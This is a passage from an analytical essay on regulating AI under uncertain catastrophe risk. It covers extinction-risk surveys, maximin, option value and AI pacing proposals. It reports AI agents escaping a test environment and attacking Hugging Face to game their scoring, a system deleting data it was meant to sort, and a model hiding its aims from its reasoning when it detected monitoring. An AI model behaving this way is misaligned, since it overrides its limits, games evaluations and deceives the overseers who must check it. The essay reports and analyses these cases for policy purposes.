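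Wording has changed the answers to other questions in these surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers' median date for human-level AI moved by more than 69 years when the question asked about the full automation of labour instead. Another survey points to the opposite conclusion about researchers' concern. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London study of more than 4,000 researchers and answers the title question with "our survey suggests not".

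Estimates can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard talk nearly the same question, and their mean answer before the talk was 50.5%.

| Who answered | Question | Median | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | A quarter said 1% or more |
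| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% | Mean 18.3% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | Nearly the same as the researchers' question | 40–60% | Mean 50.5% |

People from AI companies have given even higher figures, but often for different events. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put extinction at about 50% without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both figures appear in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Irving spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí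 lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade recruited interviewees through its own contacts and admits that its sample is unrepresentative.

Studies also differ in what they count as a "catastrophe". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Under current policies, they gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so these results are less dire than they sound beside the figures in the table. At Sunstein's value of $6 million per life, that loss is equivalent to about 17,000 deaths, which is far short of extinction.

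Language models agree with one another much more closely than people do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the researchers' question, and the answers clustered at 10%. The models learned from overlapping collections of text in which 10% is a familiar answer, so their agreement is probably closer to an informational cascade than to independent confirmation.

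The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent forecasts are easier to check. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked when an AI model would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster gave even odds of this by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, although in 2022 superforecasters had been much less worried about extinction than AI experts. The panels were different, so the comparison is loose, but a low estimate of extinction risk evidently need not come from low expectations of AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments may reasonably use forecasts of this kind, though accuracy on them would be little evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

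Even if everyone agreed on a probability of AI catastrophe, it would be unclear which efforts to prevent one the estimate already included. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that an asteroid's chance of hitting us is well defined if we ignore what people might do about it. With AI, people create the danger and also work on control as an ordinary part of making a usable product, so there is no obvious "do nothing" case to forecast. Regulators want to know how much a particular rule would lower the risk, and they can't get that from a single overall figure.

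### Opposite conclusions from the same doubt

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such probability estimates, and should instead choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, accepts that the estimates are rough but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that maximin is the right approach when a technology carries a nontrivial but unquantifiable risk of catastrophe, and that waiting for precise figures could mean acting too late. He also thinks that a rule against limiting freedom on the basis of contested beliefs would invalidate much of existing law.

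Tokson relies on a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or its equivalent. In the 2023 survey, presumably the one he meant, the share ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question's wording, so it was a majority only under the wording that produced the highest figure. He also argues that such estimates have some basis. An analyst can split the danger into three parts and look for evidence on each: that someone builds a system more capable than humans, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then destroys us. AI already beats people at many narrow tasks. Some systems have pursued the wrong goal, such as one that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it instead. Species that meet a more capable competitor have often died out.

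Multiplying three such estimates is legitimate as long as each assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but disagreements about the steps multiply too. Suppose a sceptic puts the three parts at 50%, 10% and 5%, and a pessimist puts them at 90%, 60% and 50%. The sceptic's total is 0.25% and the pessimist's is 27%, about a hundred times higher, although they never differ by more than a factor of ten on any one step. Tokson's method usefully gives people something definite to argue about, but it won't produce a figure that the sceptic and the pessimist both accept.

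His two claims are also in slight tension. If experts can estimate the risk from its parts, it is not wholly unquantifiable, and the case for using maximin is weaker. The claims are compatible if the estimates give only a broad range.

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of arguing that since nobody can foresee what AI will do, it will be fine. Alexander calls this mistake the "safe uncertainty fallacy". Cowen had written that no one foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels either, and that we should "take the plunge". Alexander replies that if a hundred-mile-long alien starship were approaching the Earth, we would have no idea what was going to happen, and nobody would find that comforting.

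Read more charitably, Cowen was arguing from past inventions, which have mostly turned out well. Alexander counters with a second comparison. A hundred major inventions have failed to wipe out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%, but by his account each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument about AI itself.

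Alexander's own position is less secure. He puts the risk of extinction at 33%, and he says that someone with no information about a claim should give it a 50% probability. That rule is the principle of insufficient reason again, which gives different probabilities depending on how one divides up the possibilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor never say that unreliable forecasts make AI safe, which would be a fallacy. But they come close when they add that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. That is a forecast about the same unprecedented future, and they defer their argument for it. Tokson would make the reverse mistake if he treated the lack of a probability as a sign of danger. The unreliability of the forecasts favours neither side. The two sides disagree about what to do by default, since Narayanan and Kapoor want proof from anyone who would restrict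 AI, while Tokson is prepared to act before anyone has it.

### Whether AI is a case of ignorance

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that even Knightian uncertainty understates the problem. They see the most advanced AI systems as a case of ignorance, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong with them. Regulators assessing a new drug know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it, but with AI they may not know which harms to look for.

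Leaving out kinds of disaster that nobody has imagined can badly distort an estimate. In a simple insurance model, the expected yearly loss is the number of disasters per year multiplied by the average loss from each. If analysts can think of only one kind of AI disaster, which would cost $1 trillion and happen once in a thousand years, they will estimate an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If there is a second kind that nobody has imagined, equally large and equally frequent, the true expected loss is $2 billion a year, twice their estimate.

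Carpenter and colleagues want to add more AI disaster scenarios to the list. Their model is an American terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta on a particular Tuesday morning. They propose that one group write equally specific stories about AI disasters and a separate group of underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be. They expect this to restrain some fears as well as raise new ones, because underwriters can give little weight to a detailed story that is hard to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably ask what evidence the underwriters had for their estimates.

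The article is convincing about how an AI disaster might happen. But maximin only requires the chooser to identify the worst outcome, and anyone can name human extinction without knowing what would cause it. Ignorance is a bigger problem at the next step, when officials have to decide which precautions would work against a danger nobody has thought of.

### A wide range

Bounded uncertainty describes the risk of AI catastrophe better than pure Knightian uncertainty or ignorance, provided the range can be very wide. Hardly anyone who has studied the question thinks one in a trillion and 99.9% are equally reasonable estimates. Even Sunstein, who sees no basis for choosing a single figure for AI, thinks regulators can usually place the probability of a harm within some range.

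The limits of the probability range are much harder to set. The spread of opinion is not a range of probabilities, because everyone could be wrong in the same direction. If an official nonetheless used the upper quartiles from 2022 as ceilings, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would give opposite answers in the invented AI table, depending on whose quartile was used. With the superforecasters' 1%, the official would permit the system, because the lowest expected value is 89 for permitting and about 39 for restricting. With the AI experts' 12%, the official would restrict it, because those values are −32 and about 33.

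The bottom of the range matters more when the precaution is cheap and the possible loss is extinction. On the lower of Weitzman's two valuations, removing a risk of one in 10,000 is worth about 1% of consumption, and removing the superforecasters' median risk of 0.38% is worth about 28%. An official confident that the risk is at least one in 10,000 therefore needs no special rule for uncertainty to defend a precaution that removes it for less than 1% of consumption. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that minimum because they suspect that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates, so the official needs evidence that the danger is real to answer them.

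### Whether the worst case is realistic

Gardiner's plausibility threshold requires this kind of evidence because it admits only realistic threats. The best recent evidence on loss of control comes from accidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, investigators from two outside organisations found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that some 700 had joined the attack. The agents attacked mainly to find out how the test scored them and to game it.

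The argument for loss of control requires systems that pursue goals their developers did not choose, in ways the developers fail to prevent, but it does not require malice. The agents did this on a fairly large scale. Nobody died, there is no sign that the agents were trying to hurt anyone, and a sceptic can fairly call the incident an elaborate way of cheating in an exam. Still, nothing like it had happened when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that there was little evidence that could change anyone's mind. It makes one of Tokson's three steps look less speculative, though it doesn't give us a probability of extinction.

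Evidence about misuse is more mixed. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Anthropic and Google have disclosed attempts to use their models to develop biological weapons. These attempts show intent but don't establish that the models helped much. Carpenter and colleagues describe an exercise in which researchers playing terrorists planned biological attacks with and without a language model, and the model made little difference. However, the exercise dates from 2024, and today's models are far more capable.

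The step from a disaster to extinction has the least support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the collapse of civilisation would not by itself cause human extinction, because people live in widely scattered places and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. Whatever destroyed the world's institutions would therefore need another way to kill the survivors. Many extinction scenarios supply one by assuming that AI will improve itself until it is vastly more capable than humans. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading companies and found them divided over whether such runaway self-improvement is even possible.

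Some well-informed people have nonetheless become more worried. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said in September 2026 that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. In a small online poll, which Playtech covers in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the publication Cybernews asked researchers how plausible, rather than how probable, it was that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Of those who answered, 30% found it very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. With only 103 participants, the poll is weak evidence, and "a major risk" is vaguer than extinction, but the results do suggest that few researchers dismiss the danger.

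An AI disaster that kills millions of people seems realistic enough to pass Gardiner's test. It would take only a capable system, short of superintelligence, and either a determined user or a serious failure of control. Whether extinction passes is less clear and depends on what "realistic" means. It passes if each step needs only some evidence or serious expert support, but not if someone must have shown how the whole sequence would happen.

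### Whether the threshold needs probabilities

This way of judging AI may still rely implicitly on probabilities, an objection Phillips-Robins makes to every plausibility threshold. He suggests that a 0.01% risk of a nuclear accident might be acceptable, while a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not. He argues that officials need numbers to set the right threshold for each danger, and that once they have them, they might as well do an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

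The AI table shows why a single probability threshold for all dangers would work badly. Suppose officials ignore any danger with a probability below 1% and apply maximin to the rest. At a 2% chance of danger, they would restrict the system, although permitting it has the higher expected value (78 against about 39). If the chance were 0.7% and the worst outcome were −10,000 instead of −1,000, they would permit the system, although restricting it has the higher expected value (about 40 against 29). The threshold should fall as the possible harm grows, but it is hard to say how far without some idea of the probability.

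A defender could base the threshold on evidence instead. Officials would ask whether anyone has described a mechanism for the disaster, whether parts of it have been seen in practice, and whether any known fact rules it out. Courts and safety inspectors routinely ask such questions without calculating probabilities. For AI, the July attack would count as evidence, but a film about killer robots would not. But such evidence matters because it suggests the disaster is more likely, so the test is still a coarse judgment of probability.

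This is fatal for anyone who claims to know nothing about the chances, because they have no grounds for calling one disaster realistic and another absurd. It is much less of a problem under bounded uncertainty. An official can be confident that a risk is above one in 10,000 without being able to say whether it is 0.1% or 10%. Phillips-Robins is wrong to think that this much knowledge is always enough for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, since the answer may differ between the low and high ends of the range. But plain maximin ignores the range once the risk passes the threshold, while Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule still uses it.

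## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

An official who can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe only within a wide range may be able to wait until the range narrows. Waiting is especially attractive when one of the choices is permanent. Under Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face a permanent loss of uncertain size and likelihood should give up something now to keep the option of preventing it later. If the loss turns out to be trivial, they let it happen and do not recover what they gave up.

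### The redwood forest

Sunstein took the idea from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who considered in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) whether to keep a redwood forest for wilderness recreation or open it to logging. Nobody knows how much people will value an untouched forest in thirty years. If the best guess today is that the timber is worth slightly more, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve the logging. But the authorities can still sell the timber later if they keep the forest and hardly anyone visits, whereas if they cut it down and later find that people would have treasured it, they cannot put back trees that took centuries to grow. Arrow and Fisher concluded that analysts should lower the expected benefits of an irreversible choice to allow for the options it destroys.

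Their argument holds even for someone who is not averse to risk and cares only about expected value. Keeping the forest has extra value because the authorities can act on what they learn later. Economists call this option value, or "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older idea that does depend on risk aversion. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Waiting has no such value if the choice is easy to undo, because the authorities can correct a mistake afterwards, or if no new information is coming, because they will face the same uncertainty next year.

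### What "irreversible" means

Sunstein distinguishes two meanings of "irreversible." In everyday speech, an irreversible loss is often a very serious one that nothing could make up for, such as the extinction of a species. In the economics of investment, the word means only that an investor cannot recover a sunk cost. A company that builds a factory can't get its money back if demand collapses, so it may be wise to wait even when the factory looks profitable. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how this theory of investment relates to Fisher's earlier work with Arrow.

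Confusing the two meanings of irreversibility can lead an analyst to count the same harm twice. The seriousness of human extinction belongs in the size of the loss. The permanence of extinction then justifies a further adjustment only if people could learn something by waiting.

Sunstein also warns that every act is irreversible if we describe it narrowly enough. An afternoon spent at the cinema, for example, can't be recovered. Read this way, the principle would apply to every decision, including every decision to take precautions, and would be as useless as the strong precautionary principle. It can guide regulators only if they reserve it for losses that are both large and hard to undo. Size and reversibility are matters of degree. For instance, the damage to a polluted lake may take decades to reverse, and the loss of a felled forest may take centuries.

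### Acting first and learning later

In the debate over climate change, "wait and learn" means continuing to emit greenhouse gases while scientists improve their estimates, and "act, then learn" means cutting emissions first. Sunstein thought option value could support acting first, because much of the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. But a power company that scraps a coal plant early can't recover the money it invested in it. Both sides can claim to be protecting an option, so they have to compare how much each option is worth.

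The important question for a regulator is which choice leaves the other available. With AI, the regulator has to hold back a release to keep the choice open, because doing nothing lets companies release their systems. American regulatory guidance from 2003 suggested that agencies consider deferring a decision when they lack data, but added that delay has disadvantages too. During a pandemic, delay could lead to a great many deaths.

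### A two-period example

Suppose a regulator can let a company release an AI system now or make it wait a year. The figures are again invented. Releasing the system now brings +100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous. Waiting costs 10, because people go without the benefits for a year. In the meantime the company tests the system. If there is a danger, the tests reveal it with probability *q*, and the regulator then shelves the system, which is worth 0. If the tests find nothing, the release goes ahead. Write *p* for the probability that the system is dangerous. Then:

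- Release now: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*
- Wait: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*(1 − *q*) − 10 = 90 − 1,100*p* + 1,000*pq*

Waiting is worth more than releasing now when 1,000*pq* is greater than 10, that is, when *pq* is above 1%. If the chance of danger is 5% and the tests catch half of all dangers, *pq* is 2.5%. Releasing now is then worth 45 and waiting is worth 60. An analyst who checked only whether the release had a positive expected value would have approved it and forgone the additional 15 from waiting.

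If the tests catch only one danger in five, waiting and releasing now have equal value. If they catch none, waiting is worth 35, which is 10 less than releasing now. A delay that provides no information has no benefit, however terrible the danger. In that case, someone who thinks the danger is too great to accept has a reason to shelve the system, but no reason to wait a year and release it anyway.

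The option value in the first case is 25, the amount the tests add to the value of waiting. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Here the tests raise the best available result by only 15, from 45 to 60, because waiting for them reduces the result by 10.

The example leaves out false alarms. If the tests also wrongly failed one safe system in ten, the value of waiting would fall from 60 to 50.5, which is still higher than the value of releasing now. Poor tests are a bigger problem when danger is more likely. At a 20% chance of danger, releasing now is worth −120 and waiting for tests that catch half of dangerous systems is worth −30. Both are negative, so the regulator should shelve the system at once. Waiting is the best choice only if the tests catch more than 65% of dangerous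 systems.

### What can be undone in AI

Publishing a model's weights is the AI decision most like felling the redwoods. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Once a company has published them, anyone can keep a copy, and the company cannot recall the copies or force their owners to install a correction. A company that keeps its weights private can still publish them later. But permanence alone is not a reason to forbid publication, because publishing the weights of a weak chatbot is just as permanent and may do no harm.

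A company that runs a model on its own servers can reverse the release by restricting the model or switching it off, but it cannot reverse all of the release's effects. For example, switching off the model does not remove a pathogen that someone has already used it to design.

Extinction is irreversible, and so is a loss of control that nobody can ever correct, but lesser failures of control may be reversible. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could still pause the work in its research clusters that involved running code or using tools with access to the internet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, fears that within 6–12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People could repair much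 of that damage, but the harm would be closer to permanent if they could never remove the botnet.

Pausing a training run is much easier to undo. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, gives as reasons for concern the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that the paused training then resumed under tighter controls.

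OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold at that point. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company was using smaller runs to study how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. This is close to what Arrow and Fisher recommended, since OpenAI postponed the large commitment while it learned from small ones. Doing so required substantial engineering work and caused "significant costs and delays" to research, and the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI can't recover this money, but it could learn more without giving up the training run.

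OpenAI spent much of the time strengthening its safeguards, whereas the regulator in the invented example only runs tests. If a year's work also has probability *q* of removing a danger, and the repaired system then brings the full benefit of 100, the threshold for *p* × *q* falls only from 1% to about 0.9%, because nearly all the gain from waiting still comes from avoiding the loss of 1,000.

A more serious difficulty is that a dangerous system might pass the tests. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI found in 2025 that a model may learn to leave its aims out of its reasoning when it detects that it is being monitored. If dangerous systems pass a test as often as safe ones, *q* is zero, and running the test for longer will not help.

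AI also differs from the forest in how people learn the relevant facts. They can find out how much they value wilderness without felling a tree, but many facts about an AI system emerge only when somebody builds it and lets people use it. A choice between full release and none is therefore too crude. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions about option value need changing when development can be partial. A company might give a few hundred organisations access to a system on its own servers and withdraw it if necessary. The company could learn more from what they do with the system than from a year of laboratory tests, but such a trial would be a poor way to learn about a danger if the first serious failure could cause permanent harm.

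### The irreversible costs of precaution

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If slowing AI also slows medical progress, some people will die who would otherwise have lived. Delay would then do irreversible harm, even if researchers learned from it and a regulator later lifted the pause. In the two-period example, these deaths are part of the cost of 10. Waiting can still be worthwhile, because an AI catastrophe would also kill people and extinction would end medical progress.

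A country that delays could also lose its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If one did and gained a decisive military advantage, its rivals might never catch up. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's first proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto himself thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead.

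Falling a few months behind a rival would not normally be a permanent loss, since companies often overtake one another. It could become permanent if AI systems start to build their successors, because whoever begins first may then pull further ahead every month. Amodei calls this recursive self-improvement and gives it as one of his main reasons for slowing down. It would make it harder to recover from either falling behind a rival or releasing a system that nobody can control.

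Rivals also reduce what one cautious company can achieve by waiting. Suppose that, with probability *s*, another company releases an equally dangerous system during the year of waiting, regardless of the test results. If the rest of the example is unchanged, waiting is now worthwhile only if *p* × *q* exceeds 1% divided by (1 − *s*). When *p* × *q* is 2.5%, *s* must be below 60%. The risk from rivals supports a joint delay much more strongly than it supports no delay.

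Any joint delay that included China would have to be reversible, so that the United States could leave in time if China cheated. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes Amodei's condition that a deal must have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that a breach would not be "militarily existential".

A precaution can also last longer than the reason for it. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may be irreversible, for instance when it requires equipment that has no other use. A company that has paid for a licence may later defend the licensing rule because it keeps out competitors. Governments are slow to admit a mistake. The American rule that required agencies to describe worst cases lasted eight years, although it led them to write about implausible disasters. An expiry date would help, but it might end a delay before anybody had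 learned anything. It seems better to say at the start which findings would end the delay, and to set a date for reviewing it in case they never arrive.

### Buying an extra year or two

Amodei's case for slowing down is an argument about option value. He thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers use it to work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. When others called for a pause in 2023, he did not see what anyone would do with the extra time, because the models of that period could not act coherently in the world, deceive people to any significant degree or carry out cyberattacks. Studying alignment risks in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

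In the example's terms, Amodei believes that *q* was close to zero in 2023 and has since become large. This is a sensible way to decide when to wait, and the July attack gives researchers a real case to study. But he also thinks extra time is valuable for public debate over how society should use AI, and legislators and voters could have started that debate in 2023 without a more capable model. He shows that a pause then would have taught alignment researchers little, but not that it would have been useless.

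According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would use the time for "operational excellence", alignment, interpretability and more testing. Testing raises *q* directly. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might raise it for systems whose concealed intentions ordinary tests could miss. Operational excellence may prevent accidents without revealing anything new about a system. He also imagines a series of checkpoints that a model could pass only if the evidence of its alignment matched its capabilities. This would make the option more useful, because everyone would know in advance what the company had to learn before going ahead.

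He does not say how much a year of this work would lower the risk, and the right length of delay depends on that. The table below extends the invented example by supposing that each year of waiting brings a further loss of 10, whatever the tests find, and that each year's tests catch half of the dangers that earlier tests missed.

| Delay | Share of dangers found | Value if the chance of danger is 5% | Value if it is 20% |
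|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | −120 |
| 1 year | 50% | 60 | −30 |
| 2 years | 75% | 62.5 | 10 |
| 4 years | 94% | 51.9 | 27.5 |
| 10 years | 99.9% | −5 | −20 |

At a 5% chance of danger, the best delay is two years. At 20%, it is four years, and a one-year delay would be worse than shelving the system. A larger catastrophe also justifies a longer delay. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the best delay at a 5% chance of danger would be five years. These results depend on learning quickly in the early years. If each year's tests caught only a tenth of the remaining dangers, waiting would not be worthwhile at a 5% chance of danger and a loss of 1,000.

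Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so". With the table's figures, ten years is too long in both columns, but the plan's supporters could reasonably reply that learning to control a superintelligent system will take much longer than finding faults in present ones. Someone who expects the main discoveries in the eighth year should not stop waiting after the second.

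Anthropic's first step is much shorter than either proposal. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level, so the waiting periods would total 84 days. Amodei does call the measure an experiment and a "first small step". Two weeks can be enough to repair a known weakness in a company's security, as OpenAI's pause suggests, but it seems unlikely to be enough to find out whether a new kind of system has hidden aims.

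Häggström compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to about 85, when the only safe course is to stop. Whether slowing down helps depends on whether the driver could see the edge in time to brake. If not, *q* is close to zero and slowing down only delays the fall. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that he sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to find this out and then stop. A promise to stop is worth little if the company would not recognise the danger in time. Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees, could make the promise more credible if they can report what they find.

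### Where waiting and maximin disagree

A regulator who follows maximin never waits in the two-period example. Shelving the system is worth 0 in every case, while waiting lowers the payoff by 10 even when the tests work perfectly, so its worst outcome is always below 0. If the tests are imperfect, the worst outcome of waiting is −1,010, because the catastrophe can still happen and its loss of 1,000 is added to the 10 lost by waiting. If the only options were releasing now and releasing after imperfect tests, a strict follower of maximin would release now, since −1,000 is better than −1,010.

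The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle depends much more on probabilities. An official who knows nothing about *p* or *q* cannot say what an option is worth. With a little knowledge, the official can use breakeven analysis to find how likely the danger must be for waiting to be at least as good as releasing the system now. If the tests catch half of all dangers, that threshold is 2%. If the official knows only that the probability of danger is between 1% and 10%, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can still be applied by comparing each option's lowest expected value in that range. These are −10 for releasing now, 30 for waiting and 0 for shelving the system, so the official waits.

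Maximin and the argument from option value also apply to different harms. A cyberattack that did enormous damage but left people able to rebuild could be the worst case that maximin requires an official to avoid, but the argument from option value would be weaker because people could recover. The loss of an obscure beetle species is permanent, so it may justify a small sacrifice to wait for more research, but hardly anyone would call it a catastrophe. Extinction through AI is both permanent and catastrophic, so someone who fears it can appeal to either principle at first. The principles lead to different decisions once good tests have found nothing and further tests are unlikely to add much. Waiting then has little option value, so a regulator following that argument releases the system if the remaining risk is low enough. A regulator following maximin withholds it for as long as the tests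 might have missed something.

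## What precaution would cost, and catastrophes on both sides

A regulator who withholds an AI system because tests might have missed a danger also withholds whatever benefits the system would have brought. Rawls accepted losing those benefits only when the chooser cares little about them, and this seems to be the hardest of his three conditions to meet for AI. Sunstein calls AI's possible gains extraordinary, and a regulator who agrees would find it hard to care little about losing them.

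### The mirror image of a worst case

Sunstein warned regulators not to overlook miracles, meaning enormous but uncertain benefits. In a 2024 article, citing the legal scholar Arden Rowell, he suggests that miracles may be a mirror image of worst cases. If officials may not ignore a disaster merely because nobody knows its probability, they may not ignore a miracle for that reason either.

Suppose that in the invented AI table a permitted system might also produce a miracle worth 1,000, as good as the disaster is bad. Maximin still restricts the system, because the worst outcomes are the same as before. But an official who weighs the best outcome against the worst restricts it only if the worst gets more than 49.5% of the weight, up from 5.8% without the miracle. If the miracle is worth 10,000, the threshold is 91%, and it approaches 100% as the miracle grows.

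Extreme benefits should have to meet the same plausibility threshold as catastrophes. Otherwise, a company could defend any product by promising that it would end death. AI already helps with protein folding and drug discovery, so large medical gains are realistic. The claim that AI will end ageing is about as well supported as the claim that it will cause extinction. Serious people expect each outcome and can say roughly how it might come about, but nobody has shown that the whole sequence would happen.

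### How much more wealth is worth

Even an enormous gain can matter little to someone who already has enough. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones tries to work out how far this applies to AI. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction for each year it runs. He says the risk figure is "completely made up".

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% chance of losing everything. This is worth doing as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Today's ratio is six, so society should start running the AI. As people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to extra consumption, and society should stop when the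 ratio reaches ten.

How soon that happens depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which Weitzman set at 2. If the coefficient is 1, society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, society stops after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and run a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit is a ratio of five, which today's ratio already exceeds, so society should never start.

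In Jones's second model, AI immediately either kills everyone or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10%. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting, including in versions where consumption becomes infinite or AI halves the death rate.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
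| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

At a coefficient of 2, even infinite consumption adds little value in Jones's formula, which scores life at today's average American consumption as 6 and life with infinite consumption as 7. Moving from 6 to 7 justifies at most a one-in-seven risk of death. Ordinary growth would supply part of the improvement anyway, which lowers the limit to one in fourteen, or 7.1%. This is the best argument that, for an already comfortable society, the low-stakes-gain condition can hold even when the gains in consumption are huge.

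The argument for precaution is weaker for people with less to spend. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, Jones's equations imply that the average American should accept an extinction risk of up to about 1.7% a year in return for 10% growth. That limit rises to 4% for someone with half as much to spend and falls to 0.8% for someone with twice as much. When a rich country restricts AI because its citizens already have enough, it also makes that choice for people who don't have enough.

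### Two models that disagree by a factor of thousands

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about AI that could do all valuable work better than people. In the April 2026 version, their main example compares growth of 1.75% without such AI to 30% with it, and discounts the future at 3% a year. The tolerable risk of immediate extinction is 45% at a coefficient of 1, about 0.28% at 1.5, and about 0.001% at 2. (At one point their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their calculations yield 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

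At a coefficient of 2, Jones would tolerate 4.9% and Growiec and Prettner about four thousand times less, although they assume much faster growth. Most of the gap comes from their assumptions about the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Jones sets this level at one-seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. That seems too high, since many people live on less and plainly want to go on living. Growiec and Prettner's results fit their equations only if today's consumption is about 47,000 times this level, which would mean that people already have nearly everything money could give them and any further gain is trivial. If today's consumption were 100 times this level, the same equations would give a limit of about 0.5% at a coefficient of 2 and about 6% at 1.5.

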